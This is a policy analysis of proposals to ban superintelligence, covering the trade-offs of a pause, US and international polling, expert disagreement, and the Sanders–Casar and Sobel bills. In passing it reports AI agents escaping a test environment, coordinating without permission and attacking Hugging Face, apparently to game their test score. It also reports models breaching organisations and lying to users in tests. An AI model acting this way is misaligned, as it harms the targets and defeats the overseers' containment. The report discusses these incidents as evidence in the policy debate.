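Safety researchers would still have plenty to study under a ban, since they understand so little about existing models. Gan reports that Amodei thinks today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and a ban that kept those models available would preserve that advantage. A ban could also free computing power for safety research. In Gan's example, a company normally uses half of its computing power to improve AI and 5% for safety. Moving the half used for improving AI to safety would give safety researchers 11 times as much computing power, but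 they would learn only about 2.2 times as fast because Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns. In Bostrom's example, progress during the short burst after AGI is more than 20 times the usual rate. It matters a lot which example is closer to the truth, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Some useful research doesn't require building a new AI system. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor on the other side of the debate, describes a calculation he did with three graduate students on a popular plan for people to control superintelligence through a chain of AI supervisors. The plan failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. A ban would not stop research like this, although nobody could fully test its conclusions.

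Gan separates the risk of creating a stronger system from the risk of continuing to operate an existing one. A pause stops only the first, so delaying it to allow more realistic research means people must live with more dangerous systems while it lasts.

### Authoritarian rule

Enforcing a ban requires officials who can locate chips, inspect data centres and question researchers. Bostrom fears that giving officials these powers could push the world towards totalitarianism. Ball is more worried that if only one approved group may study superintelligence, it will have a monopoly, perhaps as a worldwide government cartel.

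Ball fears tyranny most, more than losing to China. He imagines a state in which a few people control a tool of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has almost no power. He thinks licensing and many other kinds of regulation would make this more likely.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a ban but think superintelligence would concentrate power much more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would prevent this and give governments time to create better institutions. They add that many of the necessary powers already exist, since the United States conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills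 for the forbidden research, so officials would not need to watch everyone. Narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries could further reduce the risk of abuse.

This is a good reply to anyone whose alternative to a ban is an unregulated race, but it is less convincing to someone like Ball, who expects courts and ordinary laws to restrain AI companies as the technology develops.

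The monitoring might also have to expand. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, outside monitored facilities. If better methods kept cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, one H100 could do the work of 16 within about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues recognise that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be morally undesirable in any case. Their restrictions on research are partly meant to prevent this. A government that objected to those restrictions might therefore have to monitor far more computers.

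### A ban that never ends

Bostrom worries that governments could keep extending a brief moratorium until it became permanent. He compares them to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Even without procrastination, each new group of leaders might have a personal interest in waiting a few more decades, because powerful people are usually neither very old nor very ill. Competition would normally end the waiting, but a single international body might have no competitors. Bostrom thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises the whole idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

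A permanent ban would raise the risk of catastrophe only if the background risk is substantial. Suppose building AGI now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe but would end all background risk if it went well. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a ban would have to last about 220 years before the accumulated risk matched the risk it avoided. With 0.005% a year, it would have to last more than 4,000 years. A ban that lasted a few decades too long would therefore add little to the risk of extinction, although many people might die of diseases that AI could have cured. Clear exit conditions would help prevent a ban from lasting too long, but governments under commercial and military pressure seem at least as likely to lift it too early.

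### Bostrom's warnings about badly designed pauses

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Like natezsharpe, he worries that a premature pause would make a later one harder to win. Regulators might also produce "safety theater", with paperwork that slows useful products and takes effort away from real work on risk. A pause could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over limited resources. Under an international agreement, accusations of cheating could lead to conflict between states.

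Campaigning for a pause could cause other harms even if no government adopted one. If campaigners' warnings went unheeded and no catastrophe followed, people might ignore later warnings. Some supporters might turn to violence. AI companies might unite against their critics and give safety researchers less money and influence. The campaign might also convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the race.

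Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these are, so the length of the list is little guide to the total risk. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as an acceptable alternative to pausing. His comparison of different kinds of pause is more useful. A national moratorium with a military exemption increases the danger of militarisation and coups. An effective international ban on all new frontier systems could avoid much of that danger, but it would be more likely to become permanent, and enforcing it could lead to global oppression.

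### The Tegmark and Ball debate

Tegmark's main argument in Shapira's debate is that people can learn from mistakes with cars or fires, but not with hydrogen bombs or superintelligence. He says a law would not need to define superintelligence. It would require companies to persuade independent experts that a powerful system was safe, just as drug companies must persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and reactor builders must calculate the risk of a meltdown. Companies could meanwhile keep building controllable tools.

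Ball replies that a licensing body would be hard to confine to extreme risks. If it included unions and other interest groups, for example, it might block a safe model that advances science but threatens many jobs. He also argues that mistakes in early rules persist. The FDA tests drugs on large populations, which suits treatments for a common disease better than treatments tailored to one patient's cancer. He would generally let experience and lawsuits shape the rules first, though he accepts that lawsuits cannot deal with extinction or with damage too large for any company to pay for.

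Ball's fear about interest groups seems reasonable, and a narrow legal mandate might not fully prevent what he fears. His trust in companies seems less justified, because companies can be cautious about risks they recognise and still miss others. He doubts that any leading AI company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answers that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known about the harm.

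The two also disagree about China. Ball thinks the United States would be hurt by slowing down while others do not. Tegmark thinks Chinese leaders value control too much to let a company build something that might overthrow them. He recalls Elon Musk telling him that senior Chinese officials looked dismayed when Musk made this point in 2023, and that China issued AI rules within a month. The story is secondhand, and the timing does not show that the warning caused the rules.

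Ball and Tegmark differ most about the size of the danger. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90% if nobody regulates superintelligence. If Ball is right, even a perfect ban could reduce the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, so almost any harmful side effect would outweigh the benefit. If Tegmark is right, a ban could be worthwhile despite serious side effects. Ball also pointed out, fairly, that Tegmark spent little time defending the Statement itself. Tegmark mostly argued for licensing, although strict licensing could amount to a ban for now.

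### Which objections apply to every ban

Every ban on superintelligence would stop some safety research on the most advanced systems and require some monitoring. It would also risk lasting too long or leaving the work to a worse developer. Good design can reduce these dangers but cannot remove them. Other dangers arise only from particular proposals, and governments could avoid them by limiting chips to prevent a large hardware overhang, covering military projects, and including the other leading countries so that no country halts alone for long.

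But fixing one problem can make another worse. Limiting chips and research reduces the overhang but gives inspectors more power. An authorised project would allow safety research to continue but could become the monopoly Ball fears. Strict exit conditions prevent governments from ending a ban too early but make the ban more likely to become permanent.

An imperfect ban may still be better than none. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could waste political support and a country's lead while chips accumulate. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than doing nothing, but that going from a badly managed slowdown to a well-managed one would make a bigger difference than going from none to a badly managed one.

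## Can people be brought to see the danger?

The public seems to need little convincing. About two-thirds of Americans already tell pollsters they want superintelligence stopped or delayed, though there is little sign that they vote on it. Experts are harder to persuade, although supporters of a ban often assume that people who understood the danger would agree with them. In two careful attempts to settle the question, people who disagreed about AI risk argued for weeks or months and ended up almost as far apart as they began.

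### What people say about a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted shortly before the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. After reading short descriptions of the terms, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

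The institute was about to campaign for this policy, and its descriptions might have pushed the result up. But Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported almost the same share in a 2023 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 63% said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. So campaigners do not seem to have created this opinion.

In September 2026, the progressive firm Data for Progress polled US voters on a bill to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal body had set rules. Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, had announced the bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported it. The firm asked about the ban and the pause together, so someone who wanted only the pause could still say yes.

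Support for a ban falls sharply when people can choose something milder. In forced-choice questions reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. The ban in the second question would have stopped any system more powerful than today's, which is much broader than a ban on superintelligence.

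In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled. This standard is close to what the Statement calls for and, like strict licensing, would amount to a ban for now. Many voters may therefore accept a ban in substance but dislike the word, although they may also be imagining a standard that companies could meet fairly soon.

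Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI down than for stopping it. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full split, in which only 19% wanted companies to keep their current pace or speed up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

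Opinion outside the United States looks similar. The research company Public First polled more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico, and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports the results. Respondents chose between pausing AI development, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it, because more powerful models would bring large benefits. Pausing was the more popular choice in all six countries, but without a clear majority in any of them. All six are wealthy democracies, so the poll is no guide to opinion in China, whose government would have to join any effective ban.

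| Pollster and date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence | 63% agree |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or never | 64% agree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Safety standards, or a ban on stronger systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
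| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, September 2026 | Over 2,000 in each of six countries | Pause or continue | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |

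### How much people care

People can agree with a pollster about superintelligence without thinking about it again. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. Respondents lose nothing by calling something important, and the question does not show what they would give up. In a Quinnipiac poll, according to El Balad, 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, but 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

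Worry about extinction also fell for a while. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) surveyed more than 20,000 Americans and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023), and the Future of Life Institute cites 37% for March 2025. This happened even though AI improved enormously over those two years and experts kept warning about it, perhaps because people got used to chatbots.

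There is little evidence on whether concern about AI changes how people vote. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by an advocacy group, cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI, but that does not show how many would change their vote over the issue. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so voters who did care would find it hard to know which party to vote for.

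Data centres have become an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, partly because neighbours dislike the noise. But a politician can satisfy those neighbours by moving the data centre elsewhere, which does nothing to stop superintelligence.

Weak feelings about an issue can quickly become strong. The Argument, a magazine that polls voters, compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The magazine also found that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI already affects most. People may care a great deal about a danger once it reaches them, but a ban on superintelligence has to come before then.

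### What changes people's minds

The wording of a poll question can change the answer a lot. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. Any campaign to ban artificial general intelligence would face opponents who offered voters something like mandatory safeguards instead.

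The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested persuasion more directly in survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some respondents read headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, which made them more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Respondents were still much more worried about the immediate harms. The experiments measured answers given shortly after reading, so they are weak evidence about lasting beliefs and don't show how people would vote.

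A campaign also has to avoid making the issue partisan. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while it barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Republicans still supported the Sanders–Casar proposal almost as strongly as Democrats, so the two sides differ more over how worried to be than over what to do. That could change if Republican leaders campaigned against a ban.

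### Experts who argued for months

If experts disagree because they lack knowledge, better arguments and more time should help them agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. They made forecasts alone, debated them in teams and revised them over several months. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Nobody could check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward their accuracy, so for those the institute rewarded people for predicting each other's answers.

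The superforecasters and the AI specialists hardly converged. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. The institute found more disagreement about AI than about any other threat.

To find the reason, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) ran a second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people with opposing views for about eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

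Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether testers would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. A clear "yes" would have moved the sceptics by more than that, but they thought it unlikely.

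Misunderstanding explains little of this disagreement, since the participants spent weeks studying each other's arguments. They seem to have disagreed mostly about the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that extinction was an extraordinary claim and that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants thought that building something smarter than people was obviously dangerous unless shown otherwise. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried. So a large part of the dispute is about how soon things could go wrong.

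Events since then have cast doubt on some of the sceptics' forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave about 9%. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations of slow progress, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimate of extinction risk, because a very capable AI might still be controllable.

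### Researchers who think the danger is remote or misdescribed

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new methods slowly even when the methods improve quickly. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a clever system can do great damage only if people give it access to money, machinery or weapons, and that people can refuse that access, monitor the system or limit what it may do.

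Some opponents of a ban think it would be actively harmful because it would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. They think society would be safer with many defenders and with institutions that can recover from accidents. Hearing the MIRI argument again will not persuade someone who holds this view to support a ban.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, objects on technical grounds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), where they regard talk of superintelligence as hype that makes AI companies look powerful and distracts people from exploitation and surveillance today. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the distraction claim, at least over a few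 minutes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is the most important of these points for a ban. Superintelligence is much less dangerous if people can reliably control what it can access, but the incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt that they can.

### What ControlAI's briefings achieved

Politicians may be easier to persuade than experts, since most have no settled view on AI to defend. ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti founded, has tried to reach them one at a time. Its staff member Leticia García Martínez wrote in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians and that very few were up to date on AI or its risks. By that December, more than 100 parliamentarians backed the organisation's campaign, according to press reports. But the campaign was at that time asking for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which is much less than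 a ban.

In 2026, ControlAI went further and asked for a ban on superintelligence. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that over 70 parliamentarians from several parties publicly called on the prime minister to adopt its bill. They did so three days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. In the United States, ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, but Miotti does not say how many took it up.

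The names on a public appeal are easy to check, but it is much harder to establish whether the briefings caused people to sign, and no outside evaluator appears to have tried. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI risk may already be worried, and ControlAI has an interest in making its briefings look effective. If all 70 sat in the two Houses of Parliament, they would make up only about 5% of the members. Signing also carries very little political risk for a backbencher compared with voting against the government.

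The speed of the appeal suggests that the briefings were useful, because it would be hard to gather 70 signatures for a ban in three days from people who had never heard the argument. The briefings probably prepared politicians to act, and Coxon's resignation gave them an occasion to do so.

### Whether alarming events teach

Several alarming AI incidents became public in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had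 broken into a government health website in June and read non-public files. According to Global News, OpenAI had told Australia by emailing a department's generic address.

To supporters of a ban, the attack shows that developers cannot contain even today's agents. A sceptic could reply that the companies set up their tests badly and need better security. METR's findings partly support both views, since the agents coordinated without permission but their main goal seemed to be learning how the test would score them. As far as METR could tell, they were not aiming to harm anyone, but an agent that will attack a company over a test score is still worrying.

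Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after that summer. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison starts only in August, after the attack on Hugging Face but before Coxon resigned:

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |

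Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the Quinnipiac figure had risen by 11 points in the year before March, so the big change in attitudes came before the attack on Hugging Face. The three-point rise could easily be chance in a poll of 1,277 people, although The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that it brought the figure to its highest reading so far. The share who think AI is moving too fast did not obviously jump either. It was 71% in a YouGov poll reported in May in Çelebi's *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (2026), and 64% when the Associated Press and NORC asked a similar question in the autumn.

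These questions might miss a change in beliefs about extinction, because someone can expect AI to help with daily life and also fear that it will kill everyone. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Since AI is only one technology, the share worried about AI specifically should have been no higher, though people often worry more about a danger when it is named. By September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were worried that AI would end the human race. So fear of extinction probably rose during those months, mainly among liberals, but the difference in wording makes the size of the rise uncertain.

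In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous agents doing so. This isn't the result supporters of a ban would like, because someone who worries more about misuse might reasonably want strict controls on users rather than a ban on building AGI.

### Private belief and common knowledge

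When Coxon resigned in early September, the warning came from an insider rather than from a technical failure. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said many colleagues privately feared AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Common Dreams, several other researchers then backed him in public. One was Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

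All of this added something like common knowledge, rather than new evidence about how AI behaves. Common knowledge exists when people believe something, know that others believe it, and know that those others know this too. A legislator who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, but can speak once it is plain that many colleagues and AI researchers share the fear. That may be why over 70 parliamentarians signed within three days of the resignation, though their private opinions had probably changed much less.

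People who expect to lose have little reason to campaign, even if most of the country agrees with them, and people can badly misjudge what others think. In a 2022 study of climate policy by Sparkman and colleagues, Americans guessed that 37% to 43% of their fellow citizens supported major measures, when the true figure was 66% to 80%. Nobody seems to have measured this for a ban on superintelligence, though it would take only one extra question in a poll. The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap: only 5% of its respondents wanted fast, unregulated development, but around half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards.

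Publicity can also harden opposition. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and many of them will also have learned that President Trump opposes one. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that in the Politico poll, voters on the left preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, but voters on the right were split, 44% to 40%. If Republicans come to see a ban as something Democrats want, further warnings from researchers might persuade fewer of them than Coxon's did.

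## Have governments been willing to act?

The American and British governments oppose a ban on superintelligence, but legislators in each country introduced a bill to ban it in September 2026. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which gave the American bill a better chance of a hearing. It is still unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president.

### What the American bill would do

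Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

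The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it defines superintelligence in two ways, as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have included AGI as most people define it.

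The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown and launching unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the bill would ban owning or funding such systems as well as building them.

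This part of the bill could take effect sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because some existing models may qualify. Leading models have lied to users in tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission. A strict regulator might have to take products off the market, but a more lenient one could let companies repair them, since the sponsors' press release, republished by Orlando Advocate, says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

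The pause would begin immediately and cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that GPT-4 passed that level in 2023, so the pause would cover every leading model. The Standard reports that during the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, this rule would also stop a company from retraining a released model to make it safer, which seems like a mistake.

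The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted companies back at work could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules. The second seems more likely, given how much money would be at stake. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

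People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports that employees who had not made the decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years, and that the government could dissolve a company and seize its assets.

The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and using tools such as export controls to prevent its development abroad. But the domestic pause would not depend on those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Their objection is serious, since a halt by the United States alone might gain little time.

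The accounts of the ban mention no conditions for lifting it like those in the Statement on Superintelligence. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to act again to reverse it. The ban is therefore less permanent than it sounds, since a later Congress could repeal it even if no one had solved the alignment problem.

### Who supports the American bill

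Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Endorsing a law that could dissolve their employers took some courage, but a handful of endorsements is weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

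Not every group worried about superintelligence wants this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes the bill outright. ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and keep prices higher for American families. Casar answered this kind of worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. He is right that smaller systems could continue, but nobody could train a new leading model during the pause, so how much it would delay medical breakthroughs depends on how much smaller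 or existing models can do.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in the United Kingdom (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, wrote the draft. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says the bill aims to prevent such systems in the UK and abroad.

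Three days later, ControlAI published the letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". The signatories come from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. They include 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. But former ministers, unlike serving ones, don't have to defend the government's position.

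The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. That probably matters more than the number of names on the letter, because private members' bills very rarely become law, and those that do usually have the government's help. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but guarantees almost no time to debate it. The Commons set the second reading for Friday 13 November. Bills like Sobel's go to the back of the queue on Fridays, and if time runs out before MPs reach one, a single objection can stop it from advancing.

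A British ban would have some practical effect, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the work to California, so the letter's request for an international agreement may matter more than the bill.

### Trump's position and the White House accord

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Roll Call reports that he also described AI as a race the United States was winning against China. His government agreed that week to hold talks with China about AI, but offered no limit on how capable AI may become.

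Trump may not have meant the same thing by "superintelligence" as Sanders does. In the same speech, he announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Common Dreams concludes that he did not know the term already had a specific meaning. Even if he chose the new name innocently, it could hurt campaigners. If officials call every chatbot superintelligence, a proposal to ban superintelligence will sound like a proposal to ban all AI.

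Existing policy also favours voluntary measures. The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes some national security measures. Ruling out mandatory licensing is incompatible with the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an order Trump signed in June that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

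The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows the same approach. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. A company could therefore ignore an inconvenient auditor's report and lose only some of its reputation.

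### What the industry wants

The heads of several AI companies now want more regulation than Trump does. The Los Angeles Times reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have called for greater government oversight. Their companies are all still trying to build more capable AI, though, and oversight would leave them free to continue.

The industry's record also gives some reason to doubt that it would react well to a binding law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and to be able to shut those models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, introduced SB 53 the next year, and Newsom signed it. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their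 safety plans and report serious incidents.

Some of the industry then turned to elections. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others were backing Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. If rules on transparency and shutdown attracted this much opposition, a bill that could dissolve companies would probably attract much more.

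### What the November elections changed

The Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. The next day, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona congresswoman and one of the House bill's original sponsors, said a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day 1". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that she holds no committee leadership post. One man replied to her that he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save his life.

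AI seems to have mattered in the campaign. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. This is better evidence than earlier polls that AI can influence votes, but the question combined worries about superintelligence with worries about electricity bills. The local ballot measures against data centres are hard to interpret for the same reason. Crowell & Moring counts more than 40 that passed, while Landes counts about 33 and says that voters were mostly concerned about costs, noise and strain on infrastructure.

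Neither chamber has voted on the Sanders–Casar bill. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

In the new Congress, Democrats will chair the committees and can hold hearings that a Republican majority could refuse to hold. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so the sponsors would almost certainly need some Republicans to pass the bill. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. They would also have to win over their own party, where several prominent members have different plans.

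### Milder bills

Most of the competing proposals would regulate advanced AI without banning it. The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Obernolte also worked with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a role for independent organisations that would verify developers' safety work. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, because AI agents had escaped from controlled environments.

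The table compares the ban with some of its rivals, including one that its sponsor has not yet introduced.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Power to stop an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Federal charters and approval for advanced AI | Permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI |
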